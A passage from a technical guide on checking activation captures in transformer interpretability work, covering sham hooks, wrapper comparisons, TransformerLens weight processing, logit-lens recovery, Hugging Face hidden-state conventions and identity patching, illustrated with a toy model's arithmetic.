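A probe can learn any consistent difference between two sets of runs, including a side effect of the hook. The sham runs rule this out only if they keep the same hook attached without changing the activations. This is easy with one of Ferrara's operations, which multiplies an activation by an adjustable strength. Setting the strength to exactly 1 leaves the activation unchanged, with no rounding, so the sham run's output should match the plain run's bit for bit.

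In some runs, Ferrara removed the hook before asking the question, so any effect had to persist from the earlier intervention. An effect can persist because models usually store keys and values, the vectors that attention computed for earlier tokens, and reuse them when processing later ones. Removing a hook doesn't restore keys and values it has already changed, so the last run of a no-op test has to start with none stored.

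### Comparing a wrapped model with its reference

Many researchers capture activations from a wrapper or a rewritten version of a model for its convenient hook names. These activations describe the original model only if the two versions compute the same thing. Comparing the wrapper's output with and without no-op hooks can't test this, because both runs use the wrapper.

TransformerLens has used both approaches. Its older class, HookedTransformer, was a single implementation that developers had to make fit every architecture, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Version 3 introduced TransformerBridge, which keeps the Hugging Face model and adds uniform hook names through an adapter for each of the more than 50 architectures it supports. The adapters can still contain mistakes, so the comparison with the reference is still necessary.

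The comparison uses the setup and tolerances from the previous section and starts with a one-token prompt, which exposes mistakes in the embedding, the norms and the MLPs. With one token, attention has only one position available and gives it a weight of 1 whatever the scores are, so errors in positions, masks or attention scores don't affect the result. The comparison therefore also needs longer prompts.

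Some errors appear only on very long prompts. According to TransformerLens, its adapters have to copy settings such as the sliding window from the Hugging Face configuration. A sliding window limits how far back attention can reach. In Gemma 2, every other layer uses a window of 4,096 tokens, so a wrapper that lacks this setting would still match the reference on every prompt shorter than the window.

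### How weight processing changes captures

TransformerBridge keeps the original weights by default, whereas HookedTransformer processed them on loading in ways that make some analyses easier. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` applies the same processing in TransformerBridge, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes each step.

| Processing step | Effect on the logits | Captures that change |
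|---|---|---|
| Fold each norm's gain and bias into the next matrix | None | Norm outputs |
| Centre the writing weights | None in LayerNorm models | Component outputs and the residual stream |
| Centre the unembedding | Every logit at a position shifts by the same amount | None |
| Fold the value biases into the attention layer's output bias | None | Value vectors and head outputs |

Folding the norm moves its gain into the next matrix, so the norm only divides by the root mean square. In the toy model, this changes the unembedding rows from (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (2, 0.5). For the last residual, (1, 7), a hook on the final norm now captures (0.2, 1.4) instead of (0.4, 0.7), but the logits are still 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1.

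TransformerLens recommends this processing for logit-lens work and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. The warning applies to code that leaves out the final norm's gain, because that code gives correct logits only with folded weights. A lens that applies the model's complete final norm works with raw or folded weights.

**Centring the unembedding.** This step subtracts the average unembedding row from every row. In the toy model, the average row is (2/3, 2/3), and its dot product with the normalised residual (0.4, 0.7) is 0.733. All three logits fall by that amount, to −0.333, −0.033 and 0.367. The probabilities stay the same, because the constant cancels in the softmax:

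```
exp(z_i - c) / sum_j exp(z_j - c)
    = exp(-c) * exp(z_i) / (exp(-c) * sum_j exp(z_j))
    = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j)
```

Both versions of the toy model give 22.9%, 30.9% and 46.1%. A comparison of raw logits would report an error of 0.733 where none exists, so a processed model should be compared with its reference on log probabilities. (Models that apply a softcap to their final logits are an exception. The softcap is not linear, so a shift before it does change the probabilities.)

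**Centring the writing weights.** The writing weights are the last matrices in attention and the MLP, which produce the vectors that the model adds to the residual stream. Centring them gives every component output a mean of zero, so the captured residual differs from the original by a multiple of the all-ones vector, (1, 1, ..., 1). The model's output doesn't change, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any later component uses the stream.

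A probe reads the residual without LayerNorm, and its score can change. If m is the mean that the processing removed and 1 stands for the all-ones vector, the new score is:

```
w · (x - m*1) + b = (w · x + b) - m * sum(w)
```

A residual of (1, 7, 4) has a mean of 4. If the processing subtracts the mean from each component, the captured residual is (−3, 3, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0, 1) and bias −2 gives a score of 3 on the original and −5 on the processed version, so its classification changes from positive to negative. The mean varies from token to token, so a single change to the bias can't correct every score. The score stays the same for every token only if the probe's weights sum to zero.

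This processing is valid only for LayerNorm, since RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. The toy model uses RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean from its last residual would change it from (1, 7) to (−3, 3). The logits would then be −2, 0.5 and −1.5, and the model would predict B instead of C.

A probe should therefore come with a record of which weights produced its training data. According to TransformerLens, compatibility mode changes the weights in place and can't be undone without reloading the model. If someone enables it halfway through a notebook, captures made before and after are in different coordinate systems.

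### Finding the layer where two models diverge

If the wrapper and the reference disagree, the next step is to find the first activation that differs. TransformerLens recommends starting without weight processing, so that any remaining difference comes from the forward pass. The researcher runs each model once, caches its activations, and compares the two sets in order, from the embedding through each block's output to the final norm and the logits. In the Hugging Face model, entry 0 of `hidden_states` is the embedding and entry i + 1 is the output of block i, except that in many models the last entry is taken after the final norm.

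If the embedding and blocks 0 to 4 agree to within rounding but block 5 doesn't, the researcher then compares the parts of block 5: the norm, the queries, keys and values, the attention output and the MLP output. Hugging Face models don't return most of these, so this step needs hooks on the reference model too. Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that logs a slice of every module's inputs and outputs to a JSON file. The log can narrow the search quickly, but it won't show differences outside the logged slice.

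TransformerLens lists the causes its developers run into most often, with rotary settings at the top:

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The logits everywhere, although queries, keys and values are close | Wrong rotary base or scaling |
| The attention output, although queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key-value heads, or a wrong split into heads |
| The embedding and the first block | Missing embedding scale |
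| The residual, by a constant factor | Missing offset in the RMSNorm gain |
| The logits, mainly at the extremes | Missing softcap on the logits |
| The attention pattern, which puts nearly all weight on one token | Missing softcap on the attention scores |

Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its query and key. A setting called the base determines how fast each pair rotates. For a pair halfway through the head, the rotations of two tokens 100 positions apart differ by 1 radian if the base is 10,000, but by 0.14 radians if it is 500,000. The model applies the rotation after computing queries and keys, so they can match even when the attention scores are wrong.

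A missing embedding scale is easy to recognise. Gemma models multiply their embeddings by the square root of the width, which is a factor of about 60 for Gemma 2 9B, whose width is 3,584. According to TransformerLens, the Hugging Face embedding module for Gemma already applies this scale, so an adapter that applies it again would scale the captured embedding twice.

Some RMSNorm implementations store the gain minus 1, and the model adds the 1 back when it runs. They would store the toy model's gain of (2, 0.5) as (1, −0.5). A wrapper that doesn't add the 1 back changes the normalised residual from (0.4, 0.7) to (0.2, −0.7), and the top token changes from C to A. The error halves one coordinate and flips the sign of the other, because it is a constant factor only if all the gains are equal.

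If the unprocessed wrapper matches the reference but the processed one doesn't, the bug is in the weight processing. TransformerLens advises switching on the processing steps one at a time until the difference appears.

### Faulty captures that leave the output unchanged

These comparisons all use either the model's output or activations that the researcher matched by name. A hook that never fires can't change the logits, so it passes the no-op test.

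A hook on the wrong module also passes this check. If a researcher wants the residual stream after attention but copies the attention layer's output instead, the hook still returns nothing, so all four runs produce bit-identical outputs.

Such mistakes are likely when code selects modules by name. An example in the Hookbox documentation by Pettyjohn and colleagues attaches a hook to every module whose name contains both "layer" and "output". In BERT, this matches the output of the whole layer, a module inside the attention part, and several smaller modules within both. Printing the matched modules before the run is a quick way to notice the extra matches.

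The same hook name can refer to different tensors in different models. In compatibility mode, TransformerLens uses `hook_attn_in` for the residual stream before the norm in most models, but for the residual after attention in post-norm models such as OLMo 2. To find out which tensor a hook has copied, a researcher has to use the copy to recompute a value that the model also computes, then compare the two.

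## Recovering the final logits from the last captured residual

Only the final norm and the output layer come after the last block, so the residual stream at that point determines the model's logits. A researcher can apply both to the captured residual and compare the result with the logits from the same run. Unlike a no-op test, this comparison can detect a hook that copies the wrong tensor, at least at the last block.

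### The procedure

A hook on the last block saves its output while the model runs. The last steps then run again on the copy:

```
saved = {}
def keep(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["last"] = h.detach().clone()

handle = blocks[-1].register_forward_hook(keep)
own = model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()

z = unembed(final_norm(saved["last"]))   # includes any bias
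z = scale * z                            # only if the model scales its logits
z = cap * torch.tanh(z / cap)            # only if the model has a softcap
error = (z - own).abs().amax(dim=-1)     # largest error at each position
```

`blocks`, `final_norm` and `unembed` stand for the model's modules. In Hugging Face's Llama code, they are `model.model.layers`, `model.model.norm` and `model.lm_head`. In its GPT-2 code, they are `model.transformer.h`, `model.transformer.ln_f` and `model.lm_head`.

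The check reuses the model's final norm and unembedding on a tensor of the same shape, so the logits should match bit for bit in a deterministic setup. If the code selects one position before applying the norm, or uses a rewritten norm, numbers can be summed in a different order, and the comparison needs a tolerance.

Many studies use their own lens function instead of the model's modules. That function should go through the same test. If the model's modules recover the logits and the study's lens doesn't, the capture is fine and the mistake is in the lens.

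The check should cover every position, because padding and indexing mistakes often affect only some of them. It should also use at least two prompts, so that a cache still holding the first prompt's activations fails on the second. Any capture hook on the final norm should be removed before the check, because calling the norm again would trigger the hook and add an extra entry to the cache.

### Bias, scale and softcap

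Some models do more than normalise and multiply. GPT-2's final LayerNorm has a bias as well as a gain, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) splits each logit into a part that depends on the input and a part that comes from this bias. If n is the residual after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, and c is the output layer's own bias (zero in most models), then:

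```
logits = W_U * (g * n + b) + c
       = W_U * (g * n) + (W_U * b + c)
```

The second bracket is the same for every input. In the toy model, a norm bias of (0.1, −0.2) would add 0.1 to the logit of A, −0.2 to B and −0.1 to C at every position in every prompt. A lens that left out this bias would be wrong by those amounts.

Other models scale all their logits by a constant factor. Cohere's models multiply the logits by this factor, and IBM's Granite models divide by it. If a model multiplies its logits by 1/16 and a lens omits this step, every logit comes out 16 times too large. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become far too extreme.

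Gemma 2 also applies a softcap to its final logits, with a cap of 30:

```
softcap(z) = 30 * tanh(z / 30)
```

The softcap turns raw logits of 45 and 40 into about 27.15 and 26.10. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 5 to about 1.05. If these were the only two tokens, the first would have a probability of 99.3% without the softcap and 74.1% with it.

The softcap barely changes small logits. With the same cap, a logit of 1 falls by 0.0004 and a logit of 3 by 0.01, while a logit of 20 falls by 2.5. A lens without the softcap could pass a test with a loose tolerance if all the logits on the prompt are small, so the test prompts should include some highly predictable text, such as the end of a well-known phrase.

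### The Hugging Face list of hidden states

Many researchers call the model with `output_hidden_states=True` and read the tuple it returns instead of attaching a hook. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, this tuple has one entry for the embedding, if the model has an embedding layer, and one for the output of each layer. A model with an embedding layer and 32 blocks therefore returns 33 entries. Counting from 0, entry 12 is the output of module 11, the twelfth block.

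According to the same page, the last entry may not match `last_hidden_state`, the model's final vector, because some models normalise or otherwise process the last state before returning it. In the forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user who got 13 entries from GPT-2's 12 blocks asked whether the last one came before or after the final LayerNorm, which can't be determined from the tensor's shape.

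zucchini-nlp, a transformers developer, described the general convention in a proposed code change. For language models, the library puts `last_hidden_state` in the last slot. In most vision models, the last entry is the output of the last block before the final LayerNorm. In an ordinary pre-norm language model, `last_hidden_state` is the vector that goes into the unembedding, so the last entry is already normalised.

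ciaoyizhen (2025), in *perf*, printed both tensors for a reward model based on InternLM2 and reported that they were the same. This fits the convention, although a printout of a large tensor shows only a few of its values.

For the toy model, the tuple would be:

| Entry | Contents | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Embedding | (1, 1) |
| 1 | Output of block 1 | (3, 3) |
| 2 | Output of block 2 after the final norm | (0.4, 0.7) |

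The raw output of the last block, (1, 7), isn't in the tuple, so training a probe on it requires a hook. Otherwise the probes for all earlier layers read raw states, while the last probe reads a normalised one on a different scale.

Conventions can change between models and versions, so it is worth testing the model in use. With the hooked output of the last block in `raw` and the last entry in `last`, one of these comparisons should succeed:

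```
torch.equal(last, raw)               # the last entry is raw
torch.equal(last, final_norm(raw))   # the last entry is already normalised
```

If you have only a saved file of activations, you can still use the final norm's parameters to check whether the vectors have already been normalised. After subtracting the norm's bias and dividing by its gain, a normalised vector has a root mean square of 1 at every position, apart from the small effect of epsilon. In the toy model, dividing the normalised vector (0.4, 0.7) by the gain (2, 0.5) gives (0.2, 1.4), whose root mean square is 1. Dividing the raw vector (1, 7) by the same gain gives (0.5, 14), whose root mean square is about 9.9.

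The number of entries also needs checking, because if the list is one entry short, index −1 returns the residual from one block too early. In *All hidden states dont contain last hidden states*, zyccyz reported that the tuple from Qwen's custom model code seemed to lack the last hidden state.

Entries can also go missing when someone swaps a layer for a custom version. Hugging Face warns that its capture hooks are tied to specific layer classes and never fire on a replacement class that isn't in the library's registry. Loading a model with `from_pretrained` updates the hooks for registered replacements, but a model built directly from its configuration needs a separate call to update them.

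Some custom models don't return a tuple. According to NVIDIA's *model output utils*, they may store the final hidden state as one tensor, with the batch as its first dimension. Index −1 then selects the last prompt in the batch. With a batch of one, that is the right prompt, so the mistake may not show up until someone runs a larger batch.

### What common mistakes do to the logits

The toy model's own logits are 0.4 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.1 for C. Three common mistakes change them as follows:

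| Mistake | Logits for A, B, C | Ranking | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | C, B, A | 46% |
| Norm applied twice | 1.403, 0.614, 2.017 | C, A, B | 56% |
| Norm left out | 1, 7, 8 | C, B, A | 73% |
| Residual read one block early | 2, 0.5, 2.5 | C, A, B | 57% |

Applying the norm a second time starts from the normalised vector (0.4, 0.7), which has a root mean square of sqrt((0.16 + 0.49) / 2) = 0.570. Dividing by that gives (0.702, 1.228), and multiplying by the gain again gives (1.403, 0.614).

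Token C has the highest logit every time, so a test that compares only the top token would miss all three mistakes. In the toy vocabulary, C's logit is the sum of the other two, so it is the largest whenever both are positive. In a real model, the top token often stays on top because its logit is far above the others. Comparing the full ranking would catch two of the mistakes but miss the omitted norm, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

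In a forum thread on Llama 3.2 Vision, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user wanted to read a prediction from every layer and expected the last entry to reproduce the generated text. The user's code subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, although Llama uses RMSNorm. It also did this to the last entry, which was probably already normalised. Every token shown in the post was still correct except the first.

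The first token was always the same Chinese character, whatever the question, apparently because the code took the prediction at position 0. In the first generation step, the hidden states cover the whole prompt, and position 0 always holds the same start token. That token can't attend to anything after it, so its prediction never changes. Later steps contain only one position, so index 0 is correct there. The user noticed the indexing mistake because it changed a token, but the normalisation mistakes left the visible tokens unchanged.

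**When a second norm has no effect.** If every gain is 1 and there is no epsilon, applying RMSNorm twice gives the same result as applying it once:

```
u       = v / RMS(v)
RMS(u)  = RMS(v) / RMS(v) = 1
norm(u) = u / 1 = u
```

With these settings, the first norm turns the toy model's last residual into (0.2, 1.4), and the second leaves it unchanged. The logits are 0.2, 1.4 and 1.6 with one norm or two. The second norm also has no effect if all the gains equal some other positive number, because it divides by that number and then multiplies by it again. A LayerNorm with equal positive gains and no bias behaves the same way.

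With an epsilon of 1e-5, the second norm would shrink the toy model's vector by about five parts in a million. C's logit would fall by 0.000008, which is within the normal fp32 rounding differences between two implementations.

If a model's weights have been processed to fold the final norm's gain into the unembedding, applying the norm a second time has almost no effect. The logit recovery check therefore passes whether the capture is the raw vector, such as (1, 7), or the normalised one, (0.2, 1.4). A logit lens can use either, but a probe trained on one won't generally work on the other. Running the check with unprocessed weights or comparing the vectors directly shows which one was captured.

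### Using the pattern of errors to find the cause

The recovered logits often differ from the model's own in a way that points to the missing step. This table assumes that only one thing is wrong:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All logits are wrong by the same factor at every position | Missing logit scale |
| All logits at a position are wrong by the same factor, which varies between positions | The norm's division is missing, in a model without biases |
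| All logits at a position differ by the same amount | One of the two models has a centred unembedding |
| Each token has its own error, which is the same at every position | Missing bias |
| Small logits match and large ones are too large | Missing softcap |
| Some positions match exactly and others don't | Wrong position, padding, or a partly overwritten capture |

In the toy model, multiplying (1, 7) by the gain without dividing by the root mean square gives logits of 2, 3.5 and 5.5. Each is five times too large because the root mean square is 5, and at a position where it was 8, the logits would be eight times too large.

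Normalising twice rarely scales all the logits by the same factor, because it applies the gain twice. In the toy model, the three logits are wrong by factors of 3.5, 0.88 and 1.8. The quickest way to confirm this error is to skip the norm and see whether the logits match.

### Post-norm models

In a post-norm model, the output of the last block is already normalised. If the model has no separate final norm, the logits come from applying the unembedding directly to that output, without another norm.

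Earlier layers need a different lens. Belrose and colleagues showed that the ordinary logit lens is equivalent to setting every later component output to zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applies the same idea to the post-norm policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, but keeps the later norms, without their biases.

The later norms matter because each has its own gain. Suppose a post-norm version of the toy model has the stream (1, 1) after block 1, and the two norms in block 2 have gains of (2, 0.5) and (1, 1). With block 2's attention and MLP outputs set to zero, the first norm gives (2, 0.5). The second divides this by 1.458 and gives (1.372, 0.343), so the logits are 1.372, 0.343 and 1.715. Applying the unembedding directly to (1, 1) gives 1, 1 and 2, so A and B tie when A should lead.

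After the last layer, there are no later outputs to set to zero and no norms left to apply, so this version of the lens must reproduce the network's own output. This gives post-norm models the same check. In Leela, the check needs the vectors for all 64 squares of the board, because the output head uses them together to choose a move.

The name "post-norm" also covers models such as OLMo 2, which normalise each component's output before adding it to the residual stream. This stream is still a plain sum, with a final norm after the last block, so the ordinary procedure applies.

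### Engines that split or normalise the stream

Some fast implementations combine the addition to the residual stream and the next norm into a single operation. A layer can then return the MLP output and the stream from before the MLP as separate tensors, which the next norm adds together. EasyDeL, a library for training and serving models, has a layer-output class with separate fields for hidden states and optional residual states, so its users need to check what each field holds.

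In the toy model, a two-part output from block 2 would consist of (1, 3) and (0, 4). Their sum is the residual, (1, 7). Many hooks, including the one at the start of this section, take item 0 of a tuple. Here that would be the MLP output alone:

| What the hook saves | Vector | Recovered logits |
|---|---|---|
| First part | (1, 3) | 0.894, 0.671, 1.565 |
| Second part | (0, 4) | 0, 0.707, 0.707 |
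| Sum of both parts | (1, 7) | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 |

The first part again ranks C first, so a test that compares only the top token would miss the mistake. The hook should add the two parts and store the sum immediately.

The vector an engine returns at the end may also differ from the output of its last block. In the Llama code of the serving engine vLLM, `compute_logits` passes the model's output to the output head without applying a norm. The norm must therefore come earlier, and code that normalised this output again would make the double-normalisation mistake. Modular's MAX engine avoids this ambiguity by offering one option for every token's hidden states and another for the same states after the final norm.

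### Mistakes that logit recovery misses

**Reading earlier layers without the norm.** Suppose someone writes a lens that applies the final norm and the unembedding to every entry of the Hugging Face tuple. The last entry is already normalised, so the check fails. The obvious fix is to remove the norm from the lens. The check now passes, but every earlier reading is wrong:

| Entry | Lens with the norm | Lens without the norm | Correct reading |
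|---|---|---|---|
| 0: (1, 1) | 2, 0.5, 2.5 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0.5, 2.5 |
| 1: (3, 3) | 2, 0.5, 2.5 | 3, 3, 6 | 2, 0.5, 2.5 |
| 2: (0.4, 0.7) | 1.403, 0.614, 2.017 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 |

The original lens was wrong at one entry, and the "fixed" lens is wrong at two. In a model with 32 blocks, the "fixed" lens would be wrong at 32 of the 33 entries. The right fix is either to skip the norm only for the last entry, or to replace that entry with the hooked output of the last block and normalise every entry.

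Recovering the final logits doesn't detect off-by-one layer labels if the code reads the last entry with index −1, because that index finds the last entry however the others are numbered. If the same code uses entry 12 for module 12, it actually reads the output of module 11, and every other layer it labels this way is shifted by one too.

Results from the middle layers may not show the shift either. Sandmann and colleagues ran chess games between the layers of a network, using each layer's predictions to choose its moves. When the top-ranked move was always played, the full network was rated 2268 and the layer just before it 1670, so a shift at the end would be obvious. But layers 7 and 8 were rated 1028 and 1030, too close for a shift between them to stand out. Hooking one middle block by its module number and comparing the hooked activation with the corresponding entry would reveal the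 shift.

This check can't detect errors at earlier layers because it uses only the last captured tensor for each prompt. Every other captured tensor could be zero and the check would still pass. A more realistic fault is a script that writes each block's output into the same memory and stores a reference each time. At the end of the run, all the references point to the last block's output. Logit recovery still passes, but the lens incorrectly shows the model's final answer at every layer.

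The last entry of the Hugging Face tuple is especially weak evidence about the other entries. As zucchini-nlp's description implies, the library can fill the last entry from `last_hidden_state` instead of from the hook on the last block, so the check could pass even if every hook were wrong.

Logit recovery could miss a bug that Cyrilvallez (2026), in *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, fixed in transformers. When two threads ran the same model at once, the library mixed up their captured outputs, which Cyrilvallez described as "fully random". If the last entry came from each thread's own result, logit recovery could pass even though earlier entries belonged to another prompt. The fix went into version 5 in February 2026, and a maintainer said the version 4 releases had not received it. Capturing from several threads is still unsafe with `torch.compile`. To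 check the middle layers, a test has to write a captured residual back into the model or add up component outputs.

This check can't detect errors that the final norm or unembedding removes. RMSNorm divides out the scale, so a capture of (2, 14) recovers the same logits as (1, 7). LayerNorm also removes any constant added to all coordinates, so captures from models with and without centred writing weights can both pass.

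The unembedding also hides some errors. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) orders directions in the normalised state by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. An error of length 1 along a direction with singular value s changes the logits by a vector of length s, after subtracting any shift shared by all tokens. If s is close to zero, even a large error along that direction barely changes the logits.

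A capture error in a direction that the gain and unembedding together map to zero can still change the logits a little through the norm. If the error is at right angles to the residual and has 10% of its length, the root mean square grows by a factor of sqrt(1.01), so the logits shrink by about 0.5%. A bitwise comparison would catch this, but one with a loose relative tolerance might not, even though a probe could depend heavily on that direction.

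### How recent papers treat the last layer

Few descriptions of the logit lens give enough detail to show whether the lens would pass this check, but *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) does. It defines the last-layer vector as already normalised and multiplies it directly by the unembedding, but applies RMSNorm to intermediate states first. This is correct for a tuple whose last entry is normalised.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, avoided double normalisation by normalising a vector only if it was not already the output of a norm layer. They describe the norm they applied as the "corresponding" one, which could mean either the final norm or the next norm after that point in the model. These are the same module after the last block, so recovering the final logits doesn't show which one the code uses at earlier layers.

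Their study included Gemma 2, and they used the lens to compare the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. Their formula for the lens has no softcap. A lens that followed it exactly would overstate the gap between two large logits in Gemma 2 and fail the recovery check on a prompt that produces such logits.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses LayerNorm in its formula for the logits, but notes in a footnote that all its models use RMSNorm. Someone who copied the formula would subtract a mean that the model keeps. The paper's lens score counts how often the top token is correct, so a scaling mistake wouldn't affect it, but subtracting the mean could, as it does in the toy model.

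*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) gives a lens formula with no norm. This formula would not recover the logits from the raw output of the last block. It would recover them from the last entry of the Hugging Face tuple, which already has the norm applied, but it would read every earlier layer without the norm. The formula doesn't show whether the code used the raw output or the tuple.

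Leaving out the final norm matters more for studies that measure confidence than for those that only look at the top token. *TriLens* (2026) detects hallucinations using the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. In the toy model, leaving out the norm lowers this entropy from 1.06 to 0.59 nats without changing the top token. *TriLens* applies the final norm to the residual stream and to each attention and MLP output separately. Logit recovery can't test the readings from these single components, because only the residual after the last block has a known correct reading.

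*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to reporting the check. The paper uses the lens to follow the confidence of three models as they judge whether news articles are real, and states that the top-layer reading reproduces the model's true logits. The match matters because the paper reports that the models become overconfident in the upper layers and correct this in the final ones, and a normalisation mistake at the last entry alone would also change the confidence suddenly at the end. In the toy model, a second norm raises confidence from 46% to 56%.

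Their formula applies the final norm at every layer, so the statement holds only if the last vector is the raw output of the last block. Reporting each model's largest logit difference, the number format, and the source of the last vector would let readers confirm this.

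## Writing a captured residual back into the model

Identity patching can test the residual stream at any block, whereas logit recovery tests only the residual after the last block. A researcher captures the stream at the chosen block, runs the same prompt again, and replaces the stream at that point with the stored copy. The copy should equal the value it replaces, so the logits should stay the same. A stronger version of the test, the whole-stream patch, inserts the stream captured from a different prompt and should produce that prompt's logits.

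### The procedure

One hook captures the output of block `k`, and another writes it back in a second run:

```
saved = {}
def capture(module, inputs, output):
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved["h"] = h.detach().clone()

def write_back(module, inputs, output):
    h = saved["h"].clone()
    return (h,) + output[1:] if isinstance(output, tuple) else h

handle = blocks[k].register_forward_hook(capture)
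own = model(tokens).logits.clone()
handle.remove()

handle = blocks[k].register_forward_hook(write_back)
patched = model(tokens).logits.clone()
handle.remove()

same = torch.equal(patched, own)
```

In a deterministic setup, the two sets of logits should match bit for bit. Everything after block `k` depends on the copy, unlike in a no-op test, so damage to the copy can change the logits.

If a study saves its activations to disk and loads them later, the test should write back the loaded version. Otherwise it misses any damage from saving, converting or reordering the files.

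### Wrong formats, slices and return values

If a capture script stores an fp32 model's activations in bf16, converting them back to fp32 doesn't restore the lost precision, so the patched logits differ from the originals. Storing a bf16 model's activations in fp32 is safe, because fp32 can represent every bf16 value exactly.

Returning a tensor with the wrong format or on the wrong device usually stops the run with an error. Many hooks avoid the error by assigning the stored values into a slice of the existing output, which converts them automatically. The run finishes, and the only sign that the stored values had lost precision is a change in the logits.

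Assigning a saved residual to a slice of the output can hide a missing dimension or position. If a script saved only the last token's residual, with shape [1, 1, width], PyTorch will copy that vector to every position. At the last block, the logits at the final position would still be correct, so the comparison has to cover all positions. If the script saved only the first prompt of a batch, PyTorch may copy that prompt's residual into all the others. A batch of at least two different prompts exposes this.

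**Return values.** A hook has to return the same structure the block returned. If the block returns a tuple and the hook returns a bare tensor, the model passes only the first prompt's residual to the next block, which then usually fails or computes the wrong result.

**Scale.** Identity patching at a middle block can detect scaling errors that logit recovery misses. In the toy model, suppose the stored output of block 1 is (6, 6) instead of (3, 3). The norm before attention removes the factor of 2, so block 2's attention still adds (−3, 1), which gives (3, 7). If the MLP also adds the same vector as before, (1, 3), the final residual is (4, 10) and the logits are 1.05, 0.66 and 1.71 instead of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. The logits change because block 2 adds the same vectors to a stream that is twice as large.

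In a LayerNorm model, identity patching can still miss a constant added to every coordinate, because every norm removes it.

### Captures that the model overwrites

A hook that stores a reference instead of a copy can lose the captured values when a block adds its outputs in place:

```
h += attention_output        # changes the existing tensor
h = h + attention_output     # creates a new tensor
```

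In the toy model, the output of block 1 is (3, 3). A hook without `clone()` stores a reference to it. Block 2's attention then adds (−3, 1) in place, and the stored value becomes (0, 4). If the MLP addition creates a new tensor, the stored value stays at (0, 4). If that addition is also in place, the stored value becomes (1, 7), the output of block 2.

The logits of the capture run are still correct because the model used the right values. A logit lens on the stored vector would return 0, 0.707 and 0.707 instead of the correct 2, 0.5 and 2.5, and those wrong values don't look obviously wrong.

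Identity patching reveals the error. Writing (0, 4) back after block 1 means that block 2 starts from the wrong residual. A real block would compute new outputs from it, but keeping the old ones makes the arithmetic simple:

```
(0, 4) + (-3, 1) + (1, 3) = (-2, 8)
```

The root mean square of (−2, 8) is 5.83, and the logits are −0.686, 0.686 and 0. The model now predicts B instead of C.

The write-back hook also needs to return a clone of the stored tensor. If it returns the tensor itself, an in-place addition in the patched run overwrites the capture, and a second patched run starts from a different value.

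Calling `detach()` does not protect captured values from later in-place changes, because it removes the tensor's link to the gradient calculation but keeps the same memory. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used both `clone()` and `detach()` in their hooks. They give the gradient calculation as the reason, but the clone also protects the values. Moving a tensor from the GPU to the CPU also makes a copy, which protects the values if the hook does it immediately. If the model already runs on the CPU, `.cpu()` returns the same tensor without copying it.

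To confirm that overwriting is the cause, a researcher can store both a reference and a clone in the same hook and compare them after the run. They should be identical unless the tensor was overwritten. Hugging Face's usual Llama code creates a new tensor at each addition, so a stored reference may keep its original values. Optimised inference code often adds in place, so a script that worked without clones on one model can fail on another.

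### When transformers stopped returning tuples

Version 4.54 of transformers caused the silent bugs that Dumas describes, because its Qwen and Llama layers return the residual tensor instead of a tuple.

For prompts of 20 tokens and a model of width 4,096, common expressions now give different results:

| Code | With the old tuple | With the new tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | All prompts, [batch, 20, 4096] | First prompt only, [20, 4096] |
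| `output[0][-1]` | Last prompt, [20, 4096] | Last token of the first prompt, [4096] |
| `output[0][:, -1]` | Last token of every prompt, [batch, 4096] | Last coordinate at each position of the first prompt, [20] |
| `output[0].mean(dim=1)` | Average over positions, [batch, 4096] | Average over coordinates, [20] |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | Last token of every prompt, [batch, 4096] | Error |

With a batch of one, `output[0]` contains every correct value and only lacks the batch dimension. Selecting the last token with `[..., -1, :]` therefore still returns the right vector, but `[:, -1]` returns the last component of the vector at each position, which is 20 numbers for a 20-token prompt. If every prompt has 20 tokens, a probe can train on these numbers without raising an error.

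With a batch of eight, a script that saves `output[0]` for each batch would keep only an eighth of the data. A hook that adds a vector to `output[0]` in place used to edit all eight prompts but now edits only the first. The average effect over the batch would therefore be about an eighth of its former size, which a researcher could easily mistake for a weak intervention.

*pypi transformers 4.54.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists six breaking changes, none of which mentions the return value of layers. Elsewhere, the notes explain that the developers moved the handling of `output_attentions` and `output_hidden_states` out of the model code. This is probably why the return value changed, because layers had used the tuple to return attention weights along with the residual.

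The opposite mismatch, returning a tuple instead of a tensor, is easier to notice because the code can fail. From transformers 4.57, the model needed the tensor itself, but a custom Llama layer in one example still returned a tuple. The example failed until *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repaired the layer.

Identity patching doesn't reliably catch the 4.54 bug. Suppose an old hook reads `output[0]` and writes it back with `output[0][:] = saved`. In the new version, it reads the first prompt and writes the same values back to the first prompt. The logits stay the same for every batch size. A shape check in the capture hook is more reliable:

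```
assert h.shape == (batch_size, n_tokens, width)
```

Dumas' nnterp avoids the problem with an accessor, `layers_output`, that reads or sets the residual tensor whether or not the layer returns a tuple. Researchers who write their own hooks can use the `isinstance` test from the code above.

### Hooks during generation

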